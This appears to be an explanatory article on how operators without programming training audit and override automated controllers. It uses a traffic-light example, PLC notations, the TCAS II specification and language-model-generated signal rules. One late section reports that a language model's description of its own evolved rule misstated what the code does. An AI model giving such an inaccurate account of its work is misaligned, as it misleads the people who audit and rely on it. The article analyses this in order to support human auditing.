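# How non-specialist operators can audit and override automated controllers

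## What does it take for an operator to audit and override a controller?

An automated controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads measurements from a physical system and sends it commands. A traffic signal controller counts vehicles and switches lamps, an autopilot reads altitude and speed and moves the control surfaces, and a waterworks controller reads a tank's level and runs the pumps. A controller's control policy is the rule it uses to turn measurements into commands. Engineers write some policies line by line and produce others through machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the resulting commands do well on some measure, such as average delay.

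Each command changes the system, and the controller then measures the changed system to calculate its next command. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Because of it, an error in a policy rarely affects only one command. If a pump starts too late, for example, the water level will be lower when the controller calculates its next command.

The operator is the person who supervises a controller in use and is responsible for the result. Auditing a controller means using its logic, tests and records to establish what it does, then comparing that with what it should do. An override is a human action that replaces, limits or stops the controller's commands.

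### The people concerned

Most of the people who audit and override controllers are non-specialists only in the sense that they have no training in programming, formal logic or machine learning. They may know the controlled system far better than the programmers do. A train driver knows the route and the braking distances, but has seconds to act and sees little of the controller beyond a few indications in the cab. A pilot has practised failures in a simulator but has never read the flight software. A signaller, who sets routes for trains from a control centre, knows the track layout and the timetable, but often cannot tell why the route-setting computer held one train and released another. Plant operators recognise an odd trend in temperature or pressure long before an alarm sounds, but may not know which of several interlocks has blocked a valve.

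Other non-specialists audit or change controllers without supervising them hour by hour. A maintenance technician can tell whether a sensor reads correctly, often without knowing how the designers meant the controller to use the reading. Traffic engineers can calculate queues and green times, though many have never written software. The public official who buys or approves the system depends on others for nearly everything technical, but has months to decide and can refuse.

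### A crossing of two roads

A small invented crossing makes the work concrete. Roads A and B meet at a set of lights, and only one road can have green at a time. The controller calculates a score for each road:

score = cars waiting + (seconds since the road last had green) / 10

The road with the higher score gets the green. The policy has only two other rules: the controller forces a switch once a road has been red for 120 seconds, and each changeover takes 5 seconds, during which neither road has green.

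Suppose that A has the green light and always has 12 cars waiting, because new ones arrive as fast as others leave. One car waits on B. A's time term is zero while its light is green, so A scores 12. B scores 1 + t/10, where t is the number of seconds since B last had green, so B matches A at t = 110 and then moves ahead. With 20 cars on A, B would need 190 seconds to catch up, so the 120-second limit takes effect first. Without the time term and the limit, B would score 1 against A's 12, and its car would wait for as long as the traffic on A kept up.

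Traffic researchers call that outcome queue starvation. *Transit-MP* (2025) defines it as vehicles waiting to make a movement that never gets a green light from then on. Either a poor rule or poor measurement can cause it. For example, a controller that detects only vehicles with a data link may treat an occupied lane as empty.

Working controllers are built much like the one at the crossing. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large family that calculates a "pressure" for each phase (a set of movements that can safely have green together) by subtracting the queues on the roads beyond the light from the queues before it. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green. One variant in the review, by Wu and colleagues, weighs queue length against the time the first vehicle in line has spent on the network, as the crossing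 does in simpler form. The controller in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (Lämmer and Helbing, 2008) also combines a score with a limit. It normally serves the flow with the highest priority, but a separate supervisory rule guarantees every flow a green within a maximum interval, however few cars have arrived. The rule is there for safety, because long reds lead more drivers to run the light. The paper gives the usual changeover as 3 to 8 seconds.

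### Five tasks

Understanding a controller can mean being able to predict its next command, explain a past one, find a fault, change a rule, or override the controller, and each of these takes different knowledge.

To predict what the controller will do, an operator needs to know its rule and the current measurements. If a display shows 12 cars on A, one on B and 70 seconds since B's last green, the operator can work out that the changeover will begin in 40 seconds and that B will get a green 5 seconds after that, provided the queues stay the same.

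To explain a past command, a person also needs the measurements from that moment. Suppose a driver complains about yesterday's wait on B, and the log of lamp colours shows 115 seconds without green. The limit would have produced 125 seconds (120 plus the changeover), so the score must have caused the switch. The length of the wait depended on how many cars stood on A, which the log does not record. With that count, an engineer can also tell the driver that the changeover would have come at 60 seconds if seven cars had stood on A instead of 12. Scores that are sums of separate contributions suit this task well. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) gives an example in which the westbound score of 22.53 beats the eastbound score of 19.31. The largest single contribution, 11.04, comes from the speed of vehicles approaching on the westbound left-turn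 lane.

Finding a fault is harder. The policy at this crossing lacks a minimum green, and an operator could correctly predict the switch at 110 seconds every day without noticing. When B's light turns green, B's time term drops to zero and its score falls to 1, while A, after 5 seconds without green, scores 12.5. The controller therefore orders a change back to A at its next calculation, perhaps before the car on B has moved, and the crossing loses 10 seconds for nothing. A minimum green of 10 seconds fixes this. Al Asif and colleagues list minimum greens and clearance intervals among the differences between traffic lights and the radio networks for which researchers first devised max-pressure control, so someone who borrows the mathematics could easily omit the minimum green.

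A person who edits even a one-line rule has to know the traffic as well as the formula. A town that wants shorter waits on B could raise the weight on time from a tenth to a fifth, and B would then overtake after 55 seconds instead of 110. But with the 10-second minimum green in place, a full round of the lights would also shrink from 125 seconds to 70. Each round contains two changeovers, so the share of time in which nobody has green would rise from 8% to 14%, and the share in which A has green would fall from 84% to 71%. If A needs more than that, its queue will grow past 12, and at 20 cars the wait on B is back up to 95 seconds.

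An operator may be able to override the controller without knowing the formula. A police officer who sees an ambulance on B has to know that B needs green now, where the manual switch is, and that the 5-second changeover still applies. The officer also needs a key to the cabinet, without which even an engineer who knows the policy couldn't give the ambulance a green light.

Experimental evidence supports treating auditing and overriding as separate tasks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that laypeople best predicted the output of a simple pricing model when they could see its workings, but those who saw the workings were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes.

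### Simulatability

Simulatability is the usual term for how well a person can predict what a policy will do in a given situation by working it out by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that, given the limits of human cognition, it can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term "simulatability" in nearly the same sense.

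He also noticed that the word covers two abilities, working out one decision and reading the whole policy. In a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, the first can be much easier than the second. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, but any single decision passes through only ten of them. A technician could trace one command in a minute and still not know what the tree does in other situations. With a scoring rule, a single decision can involve most of the policy. The full controller that Ault and colleagues propose for a four-way junction has 256 adjustable numbers, and working out one decision takes more than 200 of them because the controller compares eight scores before every command. At the crossing of A and B, both abilities require only two short sums, a comparison and a check of the clock.

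Advocates of readable rules tend to overlook Lipton's conclusion that rule lists, decision trees and linear formulas are not interpretable in themselves, and that a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He was writing mainly about models that learn to predict from examples. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both senses to control policies. It uses the time a computer takes to calculate one command as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These proxies are convenient for comparing thousands of policies, but they measure software, and how closely they track a signaller's or a technician's effort is a separate question.

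The feedback loop also limits simulatability. A person who can work out each command may still be unable to predict an hour of them. Lämmer and Helbing describe two junctions whose lights follow a simple rule that clears one queue before turning to the next. Each junction copes well alone, but when traffic runs between them in both directions, they can become unstable even with the same inflow. The lights then stay green on streets whose queues have already cleared, while queues elsewhere grow without end. A person reading the rule for a single junction would find nothing to suggest this instability.

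### Program, specification and record

An auditor can examine a controller's program, its specification or the record of its behaviour. The specification is a statement, separate from the program, of what the controller must and must not do. Any of the three can have a problem even when another has none.

The program's 120-second limit complies with a specification that reads "force a switch once a road has been red for 120 seconds". If the specification instead reads "no road shall be red for more than 120 seconds", the program violates it by 5 seconds every time the limit forces a switch, because the road stays red during the changeover. An operator cannot tell which rule the town meant by reading the program alone.

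A controller can also satisfy a specification that is too weak to be useful. Al Asif and colleagues explain that researchers usually prove that max-pressure control keeps the average total queue bounded whenever any controller could. At the crossing described earlier, without the time term and the limit, 13 cars are always waiting, 12 on A and one on B. The queue is bounded, so the controller would meet a specification that asked only for bounded queues, even though one driver never moves.

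The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. HSE reprinted the 1995 analysis unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and held that its lessons still applied. The shares are imprecise because the sample is small, but the gap between 44% and 15% is wide. An auditor who compares a program line by line with its specification will mainly catch implementation errors, and will approve a program that faithfully follows a bad specification. The share of incidents caused by changes after commissioning is a reason to repeat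 the audit whenever somebody alters the system.

Records reveal problems that appear in neither document, such as a broken detector. If the detector on A sticks at 20 cars, a single car on B always waits for the 120-second limit. A log that shows such waits even at night, when A is nearly empty, points to the fault. But a log covers only the conditions that occurred. With one car on B, the limit takes effect before the score does only when A has more than 13 cars. If that never happens during a quiet week, the week's log is no evidence that the limit works.

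### A neural network in place of the score

If a supplier replaces the formula with a neural network that takes the same two counts and two times and produces the two scores, the operator can still see which road scores higher. But even a small network with two layers of 64 units contains 4,610 numbers, and every decision uses all of them. The operator can no longer work out by hand that B will overtake at 110 seconds, and an engineer no longer has a single number to change to shorten the wait on B.

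It is also no longer certain that another car on B raises B's score. Ault and colleagues call a score "regulatable" if each measurement always pushes it in one direction, whatever the other measurements are. The formula is built to have that property, but an ordinary neural network may not have it. Engineers can test the network on invented situations. With up to 40 cars on each road and up to 120 seconds of red, there are about 200,000 combinations for each road that might hold the green, which a computer can easily check but a person can't. Controllers that also take in speeds and waiting times for every lane have far too many combinations to list. Ault and colleagues expect transport agencies, which are responsible for drivers' safety, to reject signal policies that people cannot interpret and regulate. In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) likewise justify readable code by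 the agencies' need to audit, certify and manually override controllers.

The 120-second limit still holds after the replacement if it runs outside the network, with its own clock and the power to switch the lamps whatever the scores are. It is then a safety layer, which is a simple mechanism that is independent of the controller and blocks dangerous commands. An auditor can confirm that B gets green within 125 seconds without looking at any of the 4,610 numbers. But if the network always favors A and the 10-second minimum green is also outside the network, B gets only 10 seconds of green in every 135. At one car every two seconds, that lets through five cars a round, or about 130 an hour. As long as more cars than that arrive on B, its queue grows, even though the limit is working as designed.

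## Which ways of writing control logic can people read without programming training?

Engineers who write a control policy themselves can choose among many notations, including some that look like circuit drawings, some like tables and some like ordinary code. A rule that is easy to read in one notation can be hard to read in another, and every notation leaves out something that an auditor needs.

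One rule from the crossing of roads A and B is enough to compare these ways of writing control logic. While A is green, the controller starts switching to B if B's score is higher than A's and A has been green for at least 10 seconds, or if B has been red for 120 seconds.

### Ladder logic

Before factories had computers, electricians built control logic out of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. They drew the wiring as a ladder. Two vertical rails stood for the two sides of the power supply, and each rung between them showed a path for current through switches to a device such as a motor. But relay cabinets were troublesome. According to Manufacturing AUTOMATION, Bill Stone of General Motors' transmission division presented a paper in 1968 on the reliability and documentation problems at his plant and wanted an electronic replacement.

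One replacement was the Modicon 084, an early programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a rugged industrial computer that runs control programs. Its makers turned the electricians' drawing into a programming language called ladder logic. According to the history *Programmable Logic Controllers*, competing products used Boolean statements, which suited computer scientists but were hard for plant engineers and electricians to understand. All About Circuits' *Historical Engineers* says that Richard Morley's first design for the machine came several months before ladder logic, so the hardware did not depend on the drawing. The makers adopted it for the people who would read the programs.

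The crossing rule fits on one rung:

```
|--[ B score > A score ]--[ A green >= 10 s ]--+--( Start change to B )--|
|                                              |                         |
|--[ B red >= 120 s ]--------------------------+                         |
```

In a ladder diagram, conditions that follow one another on a line must all hold, and branches drawn one below the other are alternatives. The output turns on if there is an unbroken path to it from the left rail.

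The resemblance to a circuit can mislead an electrician about execution order. In a relay cabinet all the rungs are live at once, but a PLC runs them from top to bottom, repeating the cycle many times a second. Suppose a technician adds a lower rung that also switches "Start change to B", this time from a pedestrian button. In a relay cabinet, either rung could turn the output on. On most PLCs, the lower rung overwrites the result of the upper one, so whenever nobody is pressing the button, it cancels the change that the scores would have triggered. To understand "A green >= 10 s" in the original rung, the reader also has to find the separate rung that starts and resets the timer.

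### The other PLC languages

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standardises languages for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in IEC 61131-3. The current edition, *Programmable controllers* (2025), covers ladder diagrams, function block diagrams and structured text, as well as sequential function charts for organising a program. The previous edition, *Programmable controllers* (2013), also included Instruction List, a terse language close to machine code.

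A function block diagram consists of boxes joined by lines, and it suits control engineers who are used to tracing signals from sensor to valve. For the crossing rule, a box marked ">" compares the two scores. An AND box combines its output with that of a 10-second timer, and an OR box combines the result with the output of the 120-second timer. The drawing shows where each signal goes but not what the boxes store. An engineer might use a memory box to store a police officer's "hold A" command until somebody presses "release". The standard memory boxes are SR and RS. If both buttons are down, SR keeps the hold and RS drops it, so a reader has to notice the order of the two letters to know which command has priority.

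Structured text is ordinary code, best suited to readers who have programmed before:

```
IF (ScoreB > ScoreA AND GreenTimeA >= T#10s) OR RedTimeB >= T#120s THEN
    ChangeToB := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

Most people could guess what this means, and "T#120s" gives the unit, whereas a bare 120 might mean seconds or tenths of a second. But the code behaves slightly differently from the rung. The ladder output turns off as soon as its conditions stop holding, while ChangeToB in this code stays true until some other line makes it false. A reader who sees only these three lines cannot tell whether such a line exists.

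Sequential function charts divide a program into steps, with a condition between each step and the next. They suit people who think of a process as a procedure, such as the operator of a batch reactor. The crossing has four steps: A green, a changeover, B green and another changeover. The crossing rule is the condition for leaving "A green". A small letter beside each action determines how long it lasts. An action marked N stops when its step ends, while one marked S continues until another step resets it. If an engineer marks A's green lamp with S and forgets the reset, the lamp will still be green when B's turn comes.

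A program can conform to the IEC standard and still be hard to read. Since 2013 the standard has included classes, a way of organising large programs in which one piece of code inherits its behaviour from another. It also has rules for programs that run several tasks at the same time. An electrician who reads ladder diagrams comfortably may be unable to follow a program that uses these features. Safety standards restrict the languages and features that engineers may use for protective functions.

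### Matrices and tables

In refineries and chemical plants, process engineers, technicians and operators often review shutdown logic as a cause-and-effect matrix. Each row is a cause, such as high pressure in a vessel, and each column is an effect, such as closing a valve. A mark in a cell means the cause triggers the effect. Railway signal engineers use control tables for a similar purpose. For the crossing, the row "B red for 120 s" would have a mark in the column "start change to B".

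In a plain matrix, each mark means that one cause is enough to trigger the effect. The other half of the crossing rule needs two conditions at once, so an engineer would have to put both in one row or add a note. A plain matrix also omits delays, the order of the effects and whatever resets them after a trip. Readers can use it to check that no cause is missing, but it is poorly suited to predicting what happens in the next ten seconds.

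AND/OR tables handle combinations better. Here is the crossing rule in that form:

| Start a change to B | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's score is higher than A's | T | · |
| A has had green for at least 10 s | T | · |
| B has been red for 120 s | · | T |

A column holds if every line marked T is true and every line marked F is false. A dot means the line doesn't matter. The rule applies if at least one column holds.

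The dots are useful because the writer has to commit to an answer. The dot in the second line of column 2 means that the 120-second limit applies however short A's green has been. With two roads this is harmless, because A will have had 115 seconds of green by then. With a third road, A might have had green for only three seconds when B reaches its limit, and the controller would end that green. Someone who knows traffic could spot that problem without programming training. The table still doesn't show when the two clocks start, what happens after the change begins or why the limit is 120 seconds.

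The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which engineers developed to specify the software of the US Navy's A-7E attack aircraft, also uses tables. A typical SCR table defines one output. Each row belongs to a mode of the system, the cells contain conditions, and the bottom line gives the output's value when the condition above it is true. In every case, exactly one condition in a row must be true. Suppose the row "A has green" has "B's score is higher" above the value B and "A's score is higher" above the value A. With 12 cars on A and one on B, neither condition holds at 110 seconds, when both roads score 12. A simple tool can find this gap, which a reader could easily miss.

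*Requirements Engineering Management Findings Report* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the model behind these tables. SCR separates quantities in the world from the numbers that reach the software. At the crossing, the number of cars waiting on A is a monitored quantity, the detector's count is an input, and a separate relation states how the two correspond. A detector stuck at 20 cars breaks that relation even if the program is correct. However, SCR assumes that only one input changes at a time, and the programmer has to ensure this in the finished product. Size is also a problem, because the SCR-style specification for the C-130J transport aircraft contained more than 1,600 monitored and controlled quantities.

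### State machines and decision trees

A state machine diagram shows the conditions, or states, that a system can be in, with arrows for the possible changes from one to another. It shows the stored state that a rung or a line of code doesn't show. In the diagram for the crossing, anyone can see there is no arrow from "A green" straight to "B green", so the controller cannot skip the changeover. For larger systems, engineers often use statecharts, in which a state can contain other states and several machines can run side by side.

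Statecharts show priority less clearly. Suppose one arrow leads out of "A green" when B has been red for 120 seconds, and another leads to "manual" when a police officer turns a switch. If both happen at once, the diagram may not show which arrow the controller will follow. Lempia and Miller compared two commercial statechart tools. In StateMate, arrows from an outer state take priority over those from the states inside it, but when arrows on the same level conflict, the tool picks one. In Rhapsody, the order depended on the implementation. An auditor would need to know which tool produced the controller as well as read the diagram.

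As a decision tree, the crossing rule takes three questions. Has B been red for 120 seconds? If so, the change starts. If not, is B's score higher? If it is, has A had 10 seconds of green? Dulac, Viguier and colleagues, in *On the Use of Visualization in Formal Requirements Specification*, drew such trees for the flight management system of the MD-11 airliner, after graduate students had inherited a specification that others had written. One tree replaced six AND/OR tables and five pages of text, and it helped them compare cases and notice omissions. The tree gave little insight until they wrote an informal question above each column. The order of the questions also mattered, because the order that gives the smallest tree may not match how a person thinks about the problem, and a reader can easily mistake the first question for the most important one.

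### The TCAS II specification

Some of these notations were developed during a long project whose reviewers were mostly not programmers. In 1981 the FAA decided to develop TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control and issues instructions to climb or descend. From 1983 its governing document combined English with pseudocode (a detailed outline of a program), and it went through six extensive revisions. The document described a design rather than requirements, which made certification difficult. In 1990 a committee from industry and government therefore began to write requirements in English, while a research group at the University of California, Irvine, began a formal model of TCAS II as an experiment. The committee adopted the model as the official specification and abandoned its own.

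*Requirements specification for process-control systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes a model that experts on collision avoidance could read and find errors in, even though they knew little or nothing about computers. The model also had an exact mathematical meaning, so analysts could check it in ways they couldn't check a description in English.

The model's language, RSML (Requirements State Machine Language), began as statecharts and changed in response to complaints from reviewers at the FAA, aircraft and equipment manufacturers, airlines and pilots' groups. The researchers first wrote the conditions in predicate logic, which seemed natural to them, but the reviewers told them to find another notation. Replacing the symbols with English phrases hardly helped, because the logic was just as tangled. Once the researchers used AND/OR tables, the reviewers needed only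 a ten-minute tutorial before they quickly found mistakes in the model. The researchers had also found logical errors in their own formulas while looking for a new notation.

This is an experience report by the people who invented the notation. It had no comparison group, and the readers were aviation professionals who had good reason to persevere. Leveson and colleagues hypothesized that a model closer to the reviewers' own way of thinking helps them find errors, but wrote that this still needed to be tested experimentally. A controlled experiment on readability followed in 2002.

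RSML also dealt with some of the omissions described above. Each input's definition includes its units, expected range, rate of arrival, and what to do with impossible values. Constants appear with both their value and a label, such as 300 ft and MINSEP (minimum separation), so that readers don't have to look them up. At the crossing, a technician who read "120 s (MAXRED)" would know what the number is for, but not why the town chose 120 rather than 90.

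The TCAS II team had the same problem on a much larger scale. Nobody had recorded the reasons for decisions over 15 years of development, so the team could not recover the requirements from the pseudocode and its English description alone. In some places they could not tell whether something was a requirement or just a result of how the pseudocode had been written. Their model also had to match equipment already in service, so they made a simpler version more complicated to reproduce errors and poor decisions in the old document. Checklists can help reviewers notice what a specification leaves out. Leveson reported that a set of 26 criteria for finding missing, incorrect or ambiguous requirements in control systems later grew to more than 60, and that engineers were using them as a checklist.

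Internal broadcast events caused most errors in RSML, and the tables hardly showed them. These events are signals that one part of the model sends to the others when it changes, and RSML used them to fix the order of calculation. If the crossing were written in RSML, one table might update the scores and another compare them. If the event "new counts" triggered both, the comparison would use the old scores. Both tables would look correct when read separately, because the mistake would be in a single trigger line. To get the order right, the update would have to broadcast a further event, "scores ready", and that event would have to trigger the comparison.

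*Making Formal Methods Practical* (Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues) reported that nearly all the errors found in the final TCAS II specification involved internal events, and that such specifications were extremely difficult to review. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) also describes explicit events as the most common source of errors. Two successor languages, SpecTRM-RL and RSML-e, dropped explicit events. Reviewers had made the conditions readable, but most of the remaining errors were in the execution order, which reviewers could not see.

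### Is a short program easier to read?

Researchers often use length as a measure of readability, as Kohler and colleagues did when they counted the bytes in a program. The crossing rule can certainly be short:

```
c := (b > a AND g >= 10) OR r >= 120
```

This version is shorter than any above but harder to read, because it lacks descriptive names and units. Replacing "RedTimeB" with "r" would count as an improvement if we measured only bytes.

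Splitting a program into modules also shortens what a reader sees at once, but it can make the logic harder to follow. The TCAS II team first hid as much detail as possible at each level of its model. This made conditions that referred to hidden states very difficult to understand, so the team adopted the opposite principle, "information exposure", and kept most of the model to two levels. But Zimmerman and colleagues found macros, which are named pieces of an AND/OR table, almost indispensable in a model of an airliner's vertical flight control. Each of the model's builders independently started by writing macros. Hiding detail seems to work when the name stands for an idea the expert already has, such as "aircraft speed valid", and to fail when the reader has to keep looking up what the name means.

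Nesting can also make a rule shorter but harder to read. One TCAS II condition, written as a formula, has brackets inside brackets. Its AND/OR table has ten lines and six columns, one for each combination of the two ways to satisfy one part of the formula and the three ways to satisfy another. A person can check one column at a time without keeping track of brackets, but the table grows quickly. A formula that joins ten either-or choices with "and" fits on a few lines, while the equivalent table could need 1,024 columns. For rules of that kind, macros or a decision tree work better than a flat table.

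None of these devices makes a large model easy to understand as a whole. The modellers in Zimmerman and colleagues' project were aerospace students, mostly with no experience of writing requirements, who learned SpecTRM-RL from a paper and one small example. They found the finished model easy to read in reasonable chunks, but keeping an accurate picture of the whole in mind was "challenging, if not impossible". Dulac and colleagues had a specification of more than 500 pages in the same language, and even the people who wrote such documents needed help finding their way around them. Miller and colleagues built a model of about 160 pages for the mode-selection part of a flight guidance system. They reviewed it continuously by simulating it as they wrote, but an automatic checker still found several errors they had missed.

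## How are readable controllers produced by machine learning and language models?

The notations above suit people who already know the rule they want. Machine learning can find rules that nobody has thought of, but it usually produces a neural network. Researchers who want a programmatic policy, meaning explicit rules or code, can copy a trained network into a decision tree, search a small language of formulas, or have a language model write and revise the code. In each case, a computer tries many candidates in simulation, and people usually read only the best one.

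### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, starts with a neural network that already controls the system well. The network comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives rewards (for example, a point for every car that gets through) and adjusts itself to collect more. This network is the expert, and the tree that copies it is the student. Kohler and colleagues, who call the method Q-DAgger, describe it as a loop:

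1. Let the expert run the simulated system and record the states it passes through. A state is one set of measurements.
2. Label each state with the command the expert would give there.
3. Weight each state by how much a wrong command could cost.
4. Fit a decision tree to all the states collected so far.
5. Let the new tree run the system, record the states it reaches, and return to step 2.

Step 5 matters because an imperfect copy gets into situations the expert would have avoided, such as a queue of 40 cars, so the expert's runs contain no examples of what to do there. In Kohler and colleagues' tests on simple control problems and simulated robots, students trained on the states they reached themselves did better than students that only copied the expert's runs.

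The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V\*(s) − min Q\*(s, a)

where the minimum is over all available commands a. V\*(s) is the total reward the expert can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if it first gives command a and then returns to its usual policy. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.

Suppose the reward at the crossing of roads A and B is the negative of the total time that drivers wait over the next few minutes. A has the green light, with 12 cars waiting against 11 on B. Holding the green leads to 600 seconds of waiting and switching leads to 610, so the weight is the difference, 10. If A is empty and 12 cars wait on B, switching leads to 300 seconds and holding leads to 500, so the weight is 200. The tree-fitting program weights a mistake in the second state 20 times as heavily, so a small tree will use its few tests to get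 that state right.

The weights also reflect any fault in the reward. If the reward counts only total waiting time, ignoring a single car on B barely lowers it, so the state gets a low weight and the tree may never learn to serve that driver.

Lei and colleagues object that each test in VIPER's trees can use only one measurement, which makes it awkward to compare two measurements. "More cars on B than on A" is a single condition in a formula. A tree has to combine tests such as "A has fewer than 5 cars" and "B has at least 5", and an exact copy for counts up to 40 needs dozens of them. Oblique trees, which can test a weighted sum of measurements, need only one test. VIPER's weighting also requires an expert that estimates a value for each of a limited set of commands. This suits traffic lights, which have a few phases, better than a valve that can take any position.

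The finished tree has to replace the network. If the network keeps controlling the lights and the tree only explains it, an operator can follow the tree correctly and still be wrong about what the lights will do.

### Searching a small language of formulas

π-Light, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, searches for a readable formula directly. The researchers define a small language made up of traffic measurements and arithmetic operators, and a search program looks for a formula in it that gives each phase a score. As Lei and colleagues explain, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used to play board games such as Go. It builds formulas piece by piece. It might start with "cars waiting", then choose between "plus" and "times", and then pick another measurement. It runs the finished formulas in a traffic simulator and spends more of its later trials on the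 beginnings that have done well.

The resulting formulas are short, and those in Lei and colleagues' comparison fit on one line, with three to seven elements. But the language has no conditions and no measurement for an approaching ambulance, so the search cannot produce a rule for one. Engineers could add both, but this would make the search larger.

The same restriction helps an auditor, who knows before seeing the formula that it contains no branches and uses only the listed measurements.

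### Having a language model write the code

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Researchers give it a simple working controller, the controller's results in simulation and a request for improvements. The model returns changed versions, a checker rejects those that fail to run, and a simulator scores the rest. The best versions go into later requests. The language model doesn't change during this process.

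Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSignal*, used this method on fixed-time plans, which repeat the same green times in every cycle and need no detectors. They started with Webster's method, a formula from 1958 for the length of a cycle:

C = (1.5 L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the time lost to changeovers in each cycle. Y is the sum, over all phases, of the share of the road's capacity that the traffic needs. After 300 rounds of revision for one simulated junction with heavy traffic, average delay fell from 91.8 to 73.3 seconds, and average stops per vehicle fell from 1.19 to 0.63.

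The language model raised the starting program's limit on cycle length from 130 to 240 seconds, and this change alone produced nearly three quarters of the gain in the combined score. With 16 seconds of lost time and Y at about 0.87, Webster's formula gives cycles of roughly 215 to 227 seconds, so the old limit had kept the formula from working as intended.

A traffic engineer can judge that change without reading the rest of the program, and might reject it. In a 240-second cycle, any movement with less than 120 seconds of green is red for more than 120 seconds. The score included average delay and stops but not the longest red time.

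Other changes are harder to judge one at a time. Counting right-turning vehicles made the original program slightly worse but helped once the limit was higher. Another change lengthens cycles that are too short for the minimum greens. It had no effect in the tests because every cycle was already long enough, so the good results are not evidence that this code works.

Lei and colleagues' SignalClaw produces rules that respond to current traffic. In each of 30 generations, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote eight candidate rules for a simulated grid of 16 junctions. It received plain-English directions, such as to try a different structure after several generations without progress. A checker allowed only listed measurements, arithmetic, conditions and a few simple functions. A log recorded which version each candidate came from, so an auditor can trace how the final rule developed.

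*EvoSignal* (2026) divides the program into three parts. The first calculates traffic measurements, the second scores the phases at a junction, and the third can adjust those scores for traffic elsewhere. The search used two DeepSeek language models, started from 11 controllers, and ran for 200 rounds.

### Why the language model does not run the lights

Some researchers let a language model choose each phase while the lights are operating. Lei and colleagues rejected this because each call takes one to three seconds, and their signals need decisions in less than a second. The model's answers can also vary for the same traffic, which makes the controller hard to certify. Code that the model writes in advance runs in microseconds and always gives the same answer to the same inputs.

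Speed is the weaker of these reasons, because the controllers in *EvoSignal* make a decision only every 30 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to call a language model. But even if the model gives a sensible reason for each command, its rule remains in its parameters, and the stated reason may not be what produced the command. If the controller is written as code, an auditor can read the rule that will run.

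### Reading an evolved rule line by line

This is SignalClaw's best rule from one of its training scenarios, with shortened names:

```
For each lane leading to the lights:
    if waiting > 5:
        score += waiting * (max(1, distance) - distance % 3) + vehicles // 4
    elif waiting > 0:
        score += waiting * 2

For each lane leading away from the lights:
    score += min(10, vehicles) * max(0, distance - 3)
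```

The controller adds up these points over all the lanes a phase serves and gives the green to the phase with the most points. "Waiting" is the number of practically stationary vehicles, and "distance" is the average distance between vehicles. The sign % gives the remainder after division, and // divides and drops the fraction.

The first condition picks out lanes with more than five waiting vehicles. The next line multiplies that number by a factor that depends on distance, then adds a point for every four vehicles on the lane. Lei and colleagues print the language model's description of the rule, which says that it prioritises heavy queues. The factor behaves strangely, though:

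| Distance | Factor for each waiting vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5.9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 |

For distances from 1 up to just below 3, the remainder equals the distance, so the factor is zero. Five cars waiting at a distance of 2 give the lane 10 points through the "elif" branch. If a sixth car joins them, the lane gets only 6 × 0 + 1 = 1 point. The lane therefore loses most of its priority when the queue grows, which is the opposite of the described behavior.

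How often this happens depends on how the controller measures distance, and the paper gives neither the unit nor the reference points. If the unit is metres, values of 2 or 2.5 would be normal in a standing queue when measured from bumper to bumper, but would hardly occur when measured from the front of one car to the front of the next. Lei and colleagues also print a shortened version of the rule that omits the remainder, so a reader of that version could not find the problem.

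The last line of code adds points for traffic on the road beyond the lights. Four vehicles there at a distance of 20 add 4 × 17 = 68 points, while five cars waiting at the lights add only 10. Max-pressure control instead subtracts the queue beyond the lights, to avoid sending cars into a full road. There might be a good reason to reward spread-out traffic there, but the evolved rule's description doesn't mention this line. The rule also has no term for time, so a single car on a quiet lane can wait for as long as the other phases score higher.

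These discrepancies could survive the search because SignalClaw scores only the code, so a wrong description doesn't lower a candidate's score. Asking for a description seemed to help the language model write better code. In one comparison, fitness improved by 47.3% with descriptions and by 39.9% without them, but this difference is little evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

Lei and colleagues checked 50 descriptions themselves and judged 43 accurate. The other seven left out details the researchers considered minor, such as a term that adjusts for distance. At the crossing of A and B, an omitted detail of that size could determine which traffic gets the green light.

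One of the researchers also took less than 30 seconds to find the threshold in the best rule and change it from five waiting vehicles to eight. The edit would also move the sudden drop in points, so that at a distance of 2, a lane with eight waiting vehicles would get 16 points and a lane with nine would get 2.

### What the results show

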